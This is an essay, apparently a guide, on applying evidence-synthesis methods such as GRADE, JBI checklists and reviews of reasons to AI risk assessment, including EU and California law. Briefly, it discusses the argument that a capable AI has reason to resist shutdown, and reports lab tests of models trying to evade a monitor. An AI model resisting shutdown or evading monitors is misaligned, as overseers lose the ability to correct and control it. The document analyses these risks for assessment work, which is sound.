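# Using theoretical arguments, forecasts and expert judgment in AI risk assessments

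## Why AI risk reviews need more than trial methods

An AI risk assessment is an estimate of how likely AI systems are to cause some harm and how severe that harm would be. AI companies write these assessments of their own products, and laws in the European Union and California now require the largest developers to do so. Regulators, government institutes and academics also write them. Some of the evidence comes from tests of AI systems and records of past incidents. This evidence is limited for the most severe harms, so analysts also rely on theoretical arguments, forecasts and expert judgment.

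Medicine has some of the most developed rules for weighing evidence, so it is a natural starting point for AI risk reviews. But those rules are designed for effects that somebody has already measured, usually several times. Much of the medical approach still applies to AI, though its central rating scheme mostly doesn't work there without other tools.

### Systematic reviews and GRADE

Evidence synthesis means finding, appraising and combining all relevant evidence on a question by stated methods. In its best-known form, the systematic review, reviewers start by writing down the question and the kinds of study they will accept. They then search for every study that qualifies, check each one for flaws, and combine the results into a single estimate if the studies are similar enough. They commit to their methods in advance because a reviewer who picks studies after seeing the results can reach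 almost any conclusion.

Reviewers then have to say how far anyone should trust the combined estimate. In health research most of them use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a scheme that a working group of methodologists and clinicians began in 2000. Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013), in the *GRADE Handbook*, explain certainty in a review as how sure one can be that the estimate lies close to the true effect. There are four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials, in which researchers assign people to a treatment or a comparison group by lot, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only watch what happens to people who did or didn't get the treatment, starts at low. Five considerations can then lower the rating:

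- Risk of bias: the researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the results.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the studies concern different people, treatments or outcomes from those in the question.
- Imprecision: there were so few participants or events that the true effect could lie anywhere in a wide range.
- Publication bias: studies with unwelcome results have probably stayed unpublished.

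Three more factors can raise it: a very large effect, an effect that grows with the dose, and remaining distortions that would have hidden the effect rather than produced it.

GRADE users rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of any recommendation. Adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for one kind of inoperable lung cancer extends life by a few months on average. The trial evidence for this is rated high, but a guideline panel may recommend the treatment only weakly because it is so burdensome. A panel can also make a strong recommendation on evidence of very low certainty. In an AI risk review, a rating of "very low" likewise describes the evidence, so readers can't infer from it whether the danger is small.

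### Where the scheme breaks down

To measure how much AI will raise yearly losses from cyberattacks, the ideal trial would assign some of the world's criminals to have AI and the rest to do without, but nobody can run that trial. The closest feasible option is a study of uplift, which is the increase in attackers' success, speed or number due to AI assistance. For example, a team could recruit 60 people, give half of them an AI model, and count how many in each half break into a practice network.

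The study is randomised, so its evidence starts with a rating of high. A strict reviewer takes off two levels for indirectness, because the participants were volunteers rather than criminals, the practice network had no staff defending it, and the team counted break-ins when the question was about money. The reviewer takes off another level for imprecision, because sixty people is a small sample. The evidence is now rated very low before anyone has looked for bias, even though the team did nothing wrong.

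By the time the study comes out, there is also a newer model. GRADE also counts this as indirectness, but a drug remains the same molecule for decades, so an old trial loses relevance to today's patients slowly, if at all, while an AI study can lose relevance with every release. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, lists three features that separate AI from older safety-critical industries: this rapid scaling of capabilities, the open-ended range of things the systems can do, and the dependence of any harm on how people deploy them.

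One could instead compare losses before and after attackers took up AI, but this comparison lacks a control group. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks carried out without AI to become ever harder to find as criminals use AI more routinely. Existing records are also poor, since common databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part, and estimates of damage vary widely between sources. They suggest that uplift studies with recruited participants, like the 60 volunteers described above, may eventually be the only way to get a baseline, so the comparison would still depend on trials.

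Loss of control over advanced AI is an even harder case because such a catastrophe has never happened, and its absence so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the catastrophe has the same probability p each year and the years are independent. The chance of ten years without one is (1 − p)^10, which stays above 5% for any p up to about 26%. By the usual statistical standard, a decade without a catastrophe would therefore not rule out a yearly risk of one in four. The calculation also assumes the yearly risk stays constant, although the systems at the end of the decade would hardly resemble those at the start.

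A reviewer who applied GRADE faithfully to either question would rate the certainty of nearly all the evidence "very low". Those ratings would be correct, but they wouldn't be very useful, because they wouldn't distinguish a careful expert panel from a careless one, or a sound argument from a flawed one. Health research does offer some further help. GRADE methodologists have extended the scheme to evidence from models, and other reviewers have checklists for appraising texts of opinion.

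### Arguments, forecasts and elicited judgments

When measurements run out, people who assess AI risk use three other forms of evidence, and each can go wrong in its own way.

A theoretical argument leads from premises to a conclusion about what would happen. The best-known example in AI is that a system pursuing almost any goal will do worse at it if someone switches the system off, so a capable enough system has a reason to prevent shutdown. People can make this argument without having observed such a system. To challenge it, a critic has to dispute a step in the reasoning or a premise, such as the claim that advanced systems will pursue goals in this sense at all.

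A forecast is a claim about a future event, usually with a date and a probability, that someone can later check. European rules have made one kind of AI forecast routine. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask developers to sort each serious risk into tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Developers must state the assumptions behind it, and may draw on surveys and on the combined forecasts of others. Anyone with access to the estimate can later check it against whether and when such a model arrived.

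An elicited judgment is a number that analysts get by asking an expert, ideally through a set procedure and with reasons. Jackson and colleagues describe a project on AI-enabled cybercrime in which Barrett and colleagues broke attacks into steps. They asked experts how a given score on two hacking benchmarks (standard test sets for AI models) would translate into estimates such as the chance that an attacker completes a step. No one will ever check most of those numbers individually, which is the main practical difference between elicited judgments and forecasts. The two overlap, though, because a forecast is often an elicited judgment about something checkable.

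Jackson and colleagues sort the inputs to a risk model differently, into experimental data, historical data and expert estimates. Arguments are not a separate category, but the modeller still has to decide which paths from an AI capability to a harm to include, and for harms without precedent that decision rests on theory. A reviewer who appraises only the numbers will miss that reasoning.

### Probability without frequencies

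When an expert gives a 10% probability that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a national power grid before 2030, the figure is a degree of belief. It measures how strongly the expert expects the event given what they know. The expert has no cases to count, unlike a doctor who reports that a drug causes nausea in 10% of patients. One way to define a 10% degree of belief is that the expert regards ten cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the attack happens. Two well-informed people can hold different degrees of belief about the same event even if neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

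Such probabilities can still be checked for calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 20% to each of fifty events and about ten occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level; if twenty-five occur, the stated probabilities were far too low. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so it can't be judged from a single one. Forecasters also need to distinguish more likely events from less likely ones. Someone who knows that a fifth of all such questions turn out "yes", and answers 20% to every one, will be perfectly calibrated but won't show which events are more likely. Even a long record of good forecasts on questions that settle within months is only indirect evidence about the same person's forecasts for the 2040s.

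Stated probabilities also mix two sorts of uncertainty. One is randomness in the world. The other, epistemic uncertainty, comes from lack of knowledge. Say that a country suffers ten major cyberattacks a year on average, and that they arrive independently at a steady rate. The yearly count N then scatters around ten with a variance of ten, which makes a standard deviation of about 3.2. Now say that analysts don't know the rate, because they can't tell how much AI has changed it, and they think five and fifteen equally likely. The average is still ten, but the variance has two parts:

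Var(N) = E(rate) + Var(rate) = 10 + 25 = 35

The standard deviation rises to about 5.9. The first term comes from randomness, which no research will reduce. The second comes from ignorance about AI's effect, which better evidence could in principle reduce to zero. A reviewer who reports only the total hides the fact that further study might remove most of the variance (25 out of 35).

Estimating catastrophic AI risks is harder than in that example, where the analysts agreed on the two candidate rates. Jackson and colleagues note that people dispute the structure of the catastrophic scenarios as well as the values of the key quantities. Someone who thinks the argument about shutdown is confused won't accept any number that presupposes it, and averaging that person's estimate with that of someone who accepts the argument produces a figure that neither of them believes.

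### What experts have seen and what they conclude

Medical guideline writers have long had to deal with experts who know things that no study has recorded. In 1979 a Canadian task force ranked expert opinion as the lowest level of evidence, and some rankings still do. Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman (2019), in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, argue that it doesn't belong in the ranking at all. They separate expert evidence, which is what an expert has observed or experienced, from expert opinion, which is what the expert concludes. A surgeon who reports having operated on 100 patients with prostate cancer, none of whom died of it, is giving evidence, but the surgeon's conclusion that the operation works is an opinion. That opinion may well be based on the 100 patients, but they can't establish it, because many men with prostate cancer would not have died of it anyway.

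They propose treating what experts have seen like research evidence. The guideline writers ask a precise question, collect written answers on a structured form, add them up, appraise them and publish them. The panel receives the result before it meets, so that nobody can sway the discussion with a striking case that the others haven't had time to examine. The method needs exceptions for matters that come up during a meeting. While a World Health Organization panel was deciding whether nurses or doctors should freeze precancerous tissue on the cervix, it emerged that junior doctors in some countries earn less than nurses. Nobody had gathered salary data, so the members described what they knew then and there and put it on record.

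The fullest test of this form came in a guideline on catastrophic antiphospholipid syndrome, a rare disorder in which blood clots develop in several organs at once. There was little research, so the guideline team asked specialists how many patients they had seen and how large they thought the effects of various treatments were, then pooled the answers for the panel. The team appraised the pooled answers as it would a case series, which reports on a run of patients with no comparison group. It rated them very low because doctors tend to remember selectively, which creates a risk of bias, and because even all the specialists together had seen few cases, which made the estimates imprecise. The team used the answers anyway, because the panel had to recommend something and individual doctors were already choosing treatments based on far fewer cases and hazier memories.

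Specialists in this example can observe how many patients they have seen, but not the size of a treatment's effect, because that depends on what would have happened to the same patients without the treatment. So the form collected some opinion along with the evidence, even though the example was meant to show how to keep the two apart. Schünemann and colleagues also say that they have tried their forms in only a few situations and that others should test them. Trying to separate evidence from opinion still seems like good practice, but some statements don't fit neatly into either category.

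The rule works much less well for questions about the future. Reviewers might ask a specialist who investigates break-ins how much AI will raise yearly losses from cyberattacks by 2030. The specialist might report handling 60 intrusions last year and finding AI-written code left by the attackers in 14 of them. This fully counts as expert evidence, and reviewers could use a form to collect it from a hundred investigators. The specialist might also predict that losses will double. Nobody has observed 2030, so under the 2019 definition every direct answer to the question is opinion, however expert or careful the person giving it. If the reviewers apply the rule strictly, they exclude everything that directly addresses their question and keep only material about the past.

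It would be better for reviewers to record both the 14 cases in 60 and the predicted doubling, and to appraise them differently. They check the 14 cases for selection and faulty memory, as usual. They record the doubling as a judgment, together with the reasoning that leads to it from the 14 cases, and ask how the analysts elicited it and how the same person's earlier predictions turned out. That record of earlier predictions is itself an observation, and it can give reviewers grounds to rely on a forecast of something nobody has seen. Going back to the 1979 approach of counting the opinion as weak evidence would also be a mistake, because reviewers then couldn't tell what the opinion rests on.

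Jackson and colleagues warn that experts struggle to give informed judgments without data. Where good data do exist, twenty experts may all have read the same three incident reports. A reviewer who enters the reports and the twenty judgments as separate pieces of evidence then counts the reports many times over.

Both parts are weaker for loss of control. A researcher can report what a model did in a laboratory test, for instance that it tried to get around a monitor, and this is expert evidence. But inferring a catastrophe from that result takes a much larger leap than predicting the intrusions of 2030 from last year's, and there are no resolved forecasts about similar events to score anyone on. The assessment therefore depends almost entirely on the argument connecting the test result to a catastrophe, and reviewers need to examine that argument most closely.

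### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess what it calls systemic risks. The voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies with such models. Under Measure 3.1, signatories gather information that doesn't depend on the particular model. Samwald and colleagues list eight methods as examples: web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, reviews of training data, historical incident data, forecasts of general trends, expert interviews or panels, and interviews or surveys of lay people. The list doesn't rank forecasts and expert judgment below incident data, or rank the methods in any other way. It doesn't name theoretical argument, though a literature review or a panel could include it.

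Measure 3.3 covers risk modelling, which means tracing an explicit chain from a hazard to a harm. Signatories commit to using "at least state-of-the-art" methods and to building on scenarios they have already written. Under Measure 3.4, they estimate the probability and severity of the harm, either in words such as "moderate" or as a probability distribution. Measure 4.1 is the most demanding on calibration. It requires signatories to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. In setting that margin, they must consider the uncertainties of their own assessments, including, for example, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

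This may not constrain anyone much. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that providers assessing biological risk have so much discretion over methods, baselines and reporting formats that outsiders can hardly compare their results. The EU's AI Office has begun enforcement nonetheless. It gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

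California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) covers "foreseeable and material" risks that an advanced model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess these risks, and a summary of the results with each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services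 summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

The provisions on frameworks and reports don't prescribe a method for estimating risk, and the definition doesn't set a probability above which a risk counts as material. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting. California has since added rules for AI auditors, but Moses points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) that none of them requires a developer to undergo an audit. The published assessments are therefore still mostly developers' accounts of themselves.

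## Framing the question and choosing a mixed-methods design

Reviewers can't answer "Is AI dangerous?", because almost any study is relevant to it and no finding would settle it. They have to replace it with a claim that could be false. The *Manual for Evidence Synthesis* from JBI (2024), a health research organisation at the University of Adelaide, contains a template for questions about the causes of disease, in which the reviewer names the exposure, the population at risk, the outcome and, where relevant, the setting and the length of exposure. One of JBI's examples is whether drinking alcohol increases the incidence of lung cancer.

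A question about AI risk also needs a threshold, a period and an explicit comparison. The running example, how much AI will raise yearly losses from cyberattacks by 2031, could become this claim:

> In 2031, direct losses from cyberattacks on organisations in the United States will be at least 50% higher, after inflation, than they would be if attackers and defenders had only the AI systems available at the end of 2026.

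"Direct losses" covers ransoms, stolen money and repairs, but not reputational damage, which is harder to price. The 50% threshold should be the point at which whoever commissioned the review would act differently, so an insurer and a government might well choose different figures.

The comparison is the hardest part of the claim to assess. Suppose losses are $10 billion in 2026 and $20 billion in 2031, but would have reached $14 billion without AI because more business moved online. AI has then raised losses by 43% (20/14 − 1), so the claim is false even though losses doubled. In 2032 analysts can look up the $20 billion, at least roughly, but they will always have to rely on judgment for the $14 billion because nobody can observe what losses would have been without AI.

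The claim compares 2031 with 2026 rather than with a world without any AI, because attacks without AI are becoming hard to find. A team that runs an uplift study in 2029 can still give its control group a 2026 model if someone has kept a copy. The claim includes defenders because AI also helps them find and fix flaws, and the question is about the net effect.

The question "Will humans lose control of AI?" also needs to be made specific. The casualty and damage figures in California's law could serve as a threshold. Reviewers would still have to choose a time period and define loss of control, and people who disagree about the risk often disagree about the definition too.

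### Sub-questions and the evidence for them

The cyberattack claim is still too broad to research directly. Jackson and colleagues describe how Barrett's cybercrime project divided uplift into four parts: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the harm done. These multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker, the overall success rate and the loss per successful attack each rose by 10%, total losses would rise by 46%. A review of 2031 also has to cover current losses, future AI capabilities, defenders' responses and the comparison with 2026.

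| Sub-question | Incident data | Benchmarks | Uplift studies | Argument | Elicitation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How large are losses now? | Yes, with wide error | No | No | No | Fills gaps | No |
| What will AI be able to do by 2031? | No | Starting point | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| How many more attackers will there be? | Past only | No | Whether novices can attack | Motives | Yes | If someone counts them |
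| How many more attacks will each make? | Past only | No | Time saved per attack | Partly | Yes | If someone counts them |
| How much more often will attacks succeed? | Past only | Whether the skill exists | Yes, on practice targets | Partly | Carries results over to real targets | Partly |
| How much will each success cost? | Past only | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| How will defenders respond? | Past only | Partly | If the study includes defenders | Yes | Yes | Partly |
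| What would losses be with 2026 AI? | Past trend | No | With a 2026 control group | Yes | Yes | No, it never resolves |

Benchmarks help less than their prominence in AI companies' reports suggests. Jackson and colleagues consider them most useful for showing that a capability exists, rather than how likely or harmful its use would be.

Elicitation is the only column without a "no", since an expert can put a number on anything. Jackson and colleagues think elicitation is increasingly relied on partly to make up for weak tests of AI systems, and they warn that it can shift the burden of uncertainty onto subjective judgment. It seems best to elicit only what the other columns leave open. In a similar table for loss of control, though, the incident column would be almost empty, and benchmarks and uplift studies would cover only small parts of the risk, such as whether a model can evade a monitor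 in a laboratory.

### Mixed-methods designs

A mixed-methods synthesis combines quantitative and qualitative evidence under a stated plan for joining them. Reviewers need the plan because they can't average a break-in rate with an argument. JBI's *Concepts and considerations for mixed methods systematic reviews* draws on a survey by Hong and colleagues of 459 such reviews. In 95% of them, the reviewers used a convergent design, synthesising both kinds of evidence at the same time. There are two convergent designs, and according to JBI's *Developing a mixed methods review protocol*, the nature of the question determines which to use.

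In a **convergent segregated** design, reviewers synthesise the numbers and the texts separately and leave both in their original form. For the cyberattack question, they might pool uplift studies and find that novices with AI break in 50% more often, then review interviews with investigators and find that gangs struggle mainly to launder what they steal. They then arrange the findings into one line of argument, a step called configuration. In this example, they could argue that AI leads to more break-ins, but that losses rise by less because gangs have trouble laundering what they steal. One way to combine the findings is realist synthesis, a method for studying what makes a measure work, for whom and in which circumstances.

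This design suits the cyberattack question as a whole because its sub-questions call for different kinds of evidence. JBI says the design assumes that the two kinds can only complement each other, never confirm or refute each other, which is too strong an assumption for AI risk. If someone argues on theoretical grounds that AI can't help novices, and an uplift study shows that it does, reviewers should report the conflict.

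A **convergent integrated** design is for a question that numbers and texts can both answer, such as what keeps criminals from using AI more. Reviewers convert all the evidence into one form before they combine it. If 60% of investigators in a survey name account bans as an obstacle, the reviewers write this as "most investigators see account bans as an obstacle", label it along with similar passages from interviews, and group the labels into themes. JBI calls converting numbers into text qualitising. The opposite, quantitising, assigns numbers to texts.

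For this design, JBI recommends qualitising (converting numbers into words) because it is less prone to error than quantitising (converting words into numbers), but either conversion can distort the evidence. Qualitising may turn forecasts of 3% and 30% into the same statement, "experts consider it possible". Quantitising may lead to vote counting, in which reviewers sort findings into positive, negative and neutral and accept the conclusion of the largest group. A popular argument then counts for more than a better one that only one person has made.

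In a sequential design, the results of one synthesis shape the next. JBI's guidance omits this design because only 5% of the reviews in Hong's survey used it, so reviewers who choose it have to write more of the protocol themselves. It still looks like the best fit for assessing loss of control. Reviewers would start with the arguments and identify the disputed premises, such as the claim that training tends to produce systems with long-term goals. They would then collect laboratory tests of those premises, and finally ask experts about whatever the tests leave open. If they started with the experts, they would get probabilities for a scenario that each respondent imagines differently. However, experts who have read the earlier syntheses can't serve as an independent check on them.

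Climate research has had to combine evidence about the past and the future for much longer. Berrang‐Ford, Döbbe and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence synthesis for accelerated learning on climate solutions*, describe a strong tradition of model comparisons, in which researchers assess many climate models on the same question under a common protocol. They found far fewer systematic reviews of which past policies had worked, and blamed this gap for slow learning about solutions. They want researchers to do both model comparisons and systematic reviews. A cyberattack review containing only forecasts for 2031 would have the same gap, because nobody would have checked how attackers took up earlier tools.

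### Comparing ways to get a number

Some sub-questions will need a probability that nobody can measure, whatever the design. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and similar catastrophes. They rated ten methods for estimating such probabilities on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy.

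| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees (diagrams of how failures combine) | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks (linked conditional probabilities) | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very low | High |
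| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighting experts by performance or other measures | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings are informal judgments, since nobody could score these methods by how well they predict extinction. The survey of the literature is more solid. In it, 45% of the sources relied at least partly on someone's opinion without reference to specific data, models or analytical arguments. These included every source on AI. Beard and colleagues recommended structured elicitation for AI in particular. They also found that researchers kept repeating weak estimates when better ones existed.

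A more rigorous-looking method doesn't guarantee agreement. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the same simple model as Fouchier to estimate the chance that influenza research would cause a pandemic. The model multiplies the probability of a laboratory infection by that of a biosecurity failure. The two estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million, and a reviewer who recorded only the method and the result couldn't explain why.

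In a published reply, the risk analyst Seth Baum went through the same ten methods and found that the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted this trade-off but answered that the field could easily improve on both counts. Their original article supports this, citing evidence that a few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, yet few of the people who had published estimates reported having any.

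Baum also separated two probabilities that a loosely worded question runs together:

P(catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability of the initial event, and P₂ is the probability that the event, if it happens, is severe enough to count as a catastrophe. An expert who estimates a 10% chance that an AI system escapes its developer's control, and a 5% chance that such an escape passes the severity threshold, estimates a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. A reviewer who labels the 10% "loss of control" and compares it with another expert's 0.5% will report a twentyfold disagreement that may not exist.

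Baum's last objection was that only some decisions require a probability. If a safeguard is cheap and worth having at any plausible level of risk, eliciting a precise number wastes the experts' time.

### What to extract from each source

Before appraising anything, reviewers copy the same details from every source into a form. For arguments, forecasts and elicited probabilities alike, they should record the date, the exact wording, the author's employer and funder, what the author gains from being right or from being believed, the stated reasons, and the earlier work on which the source relies. Each form of evidence then needs some fields of its own:

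- **Argument:** the conclusion, every premise, who first published it, the objections that the author answers, and any observation that would count against it.
- **Forecast:** the full question with its rules for resolution, the date by which it resolves, the probability or distribution, earlier versions of the forecast, the forecaster's record, and any reward for accuracy.
- **Elicited probability:** the question as the experts saw it, who received an invitation and who answered, any training, what they had read, whether they saw each other's answers, each person's estimate with its range, and the rule for pooling.

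The exact wording of the question matters because terms change meaning between fields. *Evidence Review and Synthesis Methods Guide* (Abreu Scherer, Hey and Kumah, 2025) warns that disciplines define and measure safety differently and that much of the evidence appears outside academic journals, both of which are true of AI.

Beard and colleagues report two cases that show why incentives and procedure belong on the form. The forecasting site Metaculus has a question on human extinction that can never reward forecasters, so the site asks them to answer in good faith. In the second case, David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they disputed that it could happen. He challenged them to give a fundamental reason why not, then asked what such a disease would have to be like. After that, only one still called it impossible, arguing that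 public health measures would always stop it. The experts also refused to be quoted because they feared for their reputations. A form that recorded only their final estimates would not show how much the conversation had changed their minds.

Reviewers need individual answers because medians don't combine properly, as Beard and colleagues point out. Imagine that three experts estimate the chance of superintelligence, and the chance of extinction if it arrives, as follows:

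| Expert | Superintelligence | Extinction if it arrives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The medians of the first two columns are 50% and 20%, which multiply to 10%, but the experts' median estimate for both together is 2%. If the analysts publish only the first two medians, the reviewer can't tell that 10% is wrong.

### JBI's checklists for texts

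Many AI risk sources are essays, incident reports and company policies. Schünemann and colleagues would separate the opinions in them from the evidence, but JBI's *Evidence from expert opinion* argues that opinion is legitimate evidence where research is lacking. JBI has had a method for reviewing such texts since 2004. *Textual evidence systematic reviews series paper 3* (McArthur, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that JBI replaced its single general appraisal tool after a group of methodologists concluded that the right way to test a source depends on the type of text. *Systematic reviews of textual evidence* (Pearson, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) sets out the revised method, which has separate checklists for narrative, expert opinion and policy.

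Two reviewers appraise each text independently and settle disagreements by consensus or through a third person. JBI's *Assessment of quality* requires them to agree in advance on what counts as an acceptable answer and on any rule for excluding weak texts.

Reviewers assess a narrative, such as an investigator's account of a break-in, mainly for authenticity. Those using JBI's narrative checklist consider whether the narrator is credible, whether the account explains its setting and unfolds in a logical order, and whether its conclusions follow from the events. When they assess a policy, such as a company's safety framework, they look for credibility. The seven questions in JBI's policy checklist cover who wrote the policy, whether the people affected had a say, how the writers handled competing interests, and how they gathered evidence and reached their recommendations.

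For expert opinion the focus is on motive. Reviewers who use JBI's *Checklist for Textual Evidence* (2020) answer yes, no, unclear or not applicable to six questions:

1. Is the source of the opinion clear?
2. Does the source have standing in the field?
3. Does the opinion centre on the interests of the people affected, and not on those of a profession or institution?
4. Does a logical argument support the conclusion?
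5. Does the author refer to the existing literature?
6. Does the author defend any conflict with that literature?

These questions help reviewers screen out anonymous posts, disguised lobbying and unsupported claims, but they don't test accuracy. Two security researchers with good credentials can both score six out of six if they give reasons and cite the literature, even if one argues that cyberattack losses will triple by 2031 and the other that they will hardly change. The JBI checklist has no questions about calibration, the author's track record of predictions, or whether the opinion is precise enough to check. A superforecaster, a generalist with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, might even fail the question about standing. The checklist works as a first filter for AI risk reviews, but reviewers have to add the missing questions.

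### Counting the same evidence twice

The checklists also can't show that two good sources rely on the same argument, because reviewers appraise each text separately. Suppose an argument should double the odds of some catastrophe, raising its probability from 1% to about 2%. If ten papers repeat the argument and a reviewer treats each one as new evidence, the odds double ten times, which multiplies them by 1,024 and raises the probability to 91%.

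The remedy is to give the argument one entry, list the ten papers under it, and record only what each paper adds, such as support for a premise or a reply to an objection. If ten people examined the argument independently and found no flaw, that is still some reason to trust it, though far less than ten separate arguments would be.

Numbers also get repeated from one publication to another. *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the risk of existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, and *Extinction of the human species* (2025) repeats the figure. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, participants gave a median estimate of 2% for the probability that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Millett and Snyder-Beattie used that survey as one of their three ways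 to estimate the risk, but warned that it was probably unreliable. Beard and colleagues list the survey and the 2017 paper separately, which is appropriate for a catalogue, but anyone who averaged the survey with the paper's survey-based estimate would count the same conference participants twice.

Double counting is harder to spot when the respondents to an expert survey have read the studies in the review. Suppose an uplift study finds a 40-point rise in break-ins with a standard error of 20 points, and an expert survey gives the same estimate with the same error. If the reviewer pools them as independent, the calculated standard error falls to 20/√2, or about 14 points. But if the experts only repeated the study's result, the correct standard error is still 20 points.

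Shared reading also makes a large panel less informative than it looks. When the experts' errors are equally large and any two of them have correlation ρ, the average of n experts is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With twenty experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9.

Reviewers can avoid much of this by asking experts only about what the studies leave open. In the cyberattack example, they might ask how far a result from an undefended practice network carries over to a company with security staff, then use the answer to adjust the study's result. If they also need the experts' overall view, they can ask for it before and after showing them the study. Beard and colleagues describe a related technique from Tonn and Stiefel, in which people state how much each piece of evidence changes their view, separately from what they believed at the start.

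Tonn and Stiefel also proposed showing a panel the results of every method before asking for its final judgment. Beard and colleagues objected that this would blend perspectives that are more useful when kept separate. Reviewers who still use such a panel can report its verdict instead of the separate results, but they can't count it as additional evidence alongside them.

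## Appraising theoretical arguments

JBI's checklist for expert opinion has a single question about the logic of an argument, and a yes or no doesn't help much with an essay in which five premises are sound and the sixth is a guess. If an assessment depends on an argument, reviewers need to take it apart, which they can do in five steps:

1. Collect the published versions of the argument, along with the objections to it.
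2. Restate it as numbered premises and a conclusion.
3. Test whether the conclusion follows from the premises.
4. List the evidence for and against each premise.
5. Record which premise the disagreement turns on.

### Collecting the reasons

Researchers in bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, have a method for the first step. They often face a large literature of arguments on a question that no trial could settle, such as whether participants in a drug trial should keep getting the drug afterwards. McCullough and colleagues proposed reviewing these arguments much as others review trials. The reviewer scores each publication 0 or 1 on each of five points, including the quality of its argument, and adds up the points. The scores help the reviewer decide what the literature as a whole concludes.

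Sofaer and Strech (2011), in *The Need for Systematic Reviews of Reasons*, objected that a literature may omit strong reasons, and that one set of reasons can reasonably support several conclusions. They also expected reviewers to disagree about scores. For example, it was unclear what score a valid argument with a false premise deserves, and checking whether the premises are true can take a lot of research.

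They proposed a systematic review of reasons instead, in which reviewers ask the factual question of which reasons people have given for and against a view. *How to write a systematic review of reasons* (Strech and Sofaer, 2012) explains how to carry one out. Reviewers set the question and search the literature as in any systematic review. In each publication, they then mark every passage that gives a reason. They record the reason's broad and narrow types, whether the author uses it for or against the view, and whether the author accepts it, rejects it or does neither. Finally, they remove repeats within each publication and report how often each type occurs and on which side.

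For the cyberattack claim, reviewers could ask what reasons people give for thinking that AI will or won't raise losses. One narrow type of reason would be that AI makes software flaws easier to find. Some authors will use it to predict higher losses, because attackers find the flaws, and others to predict lower losses, because defenders do. Reviewers also need to record who accepts each reason, since thirty papers could mention the same reason and all reject it.

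Bioethicists have since adopted some of the safeguards used in medical reviews. For the 2025 review *Conscientious objection in euthanasia and assisted suicide*, researchers registered their protocol in advance and followed RESERVE, a reporting standard for reviews in ethics. *Fallacious, misleading and unhelpful*, however, argues for dropping the term "systematic review" from bioethics.

*Did we describe what you meant?*, which tested the validity of one such review, describes the method as purely descriptive. That suits a moral question on which reasonable people may always differ. But whether advanced AI systems will seek power is a factual question on which new evidence continues to emerge, so reviewers of AI risk should also judge the premises. They should judge each premise separately, because the objections to a single overall score apply equally to AI.

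### Restating an argument and testing it

Authors seldom write down every premise. For example, someone might argue that AI will raise losses from cyberattacks because it makes software flaws easier to find. A reviewer can test this argument by trying to imagine the premise being true and the conclusion false. Defenders might find most of the flaws first and fix them, so the argument also depends on the premise that attackers will exploit new flaws faster than defenders repair them. Once someone has written this premise down, it is clearly the one to investigate.

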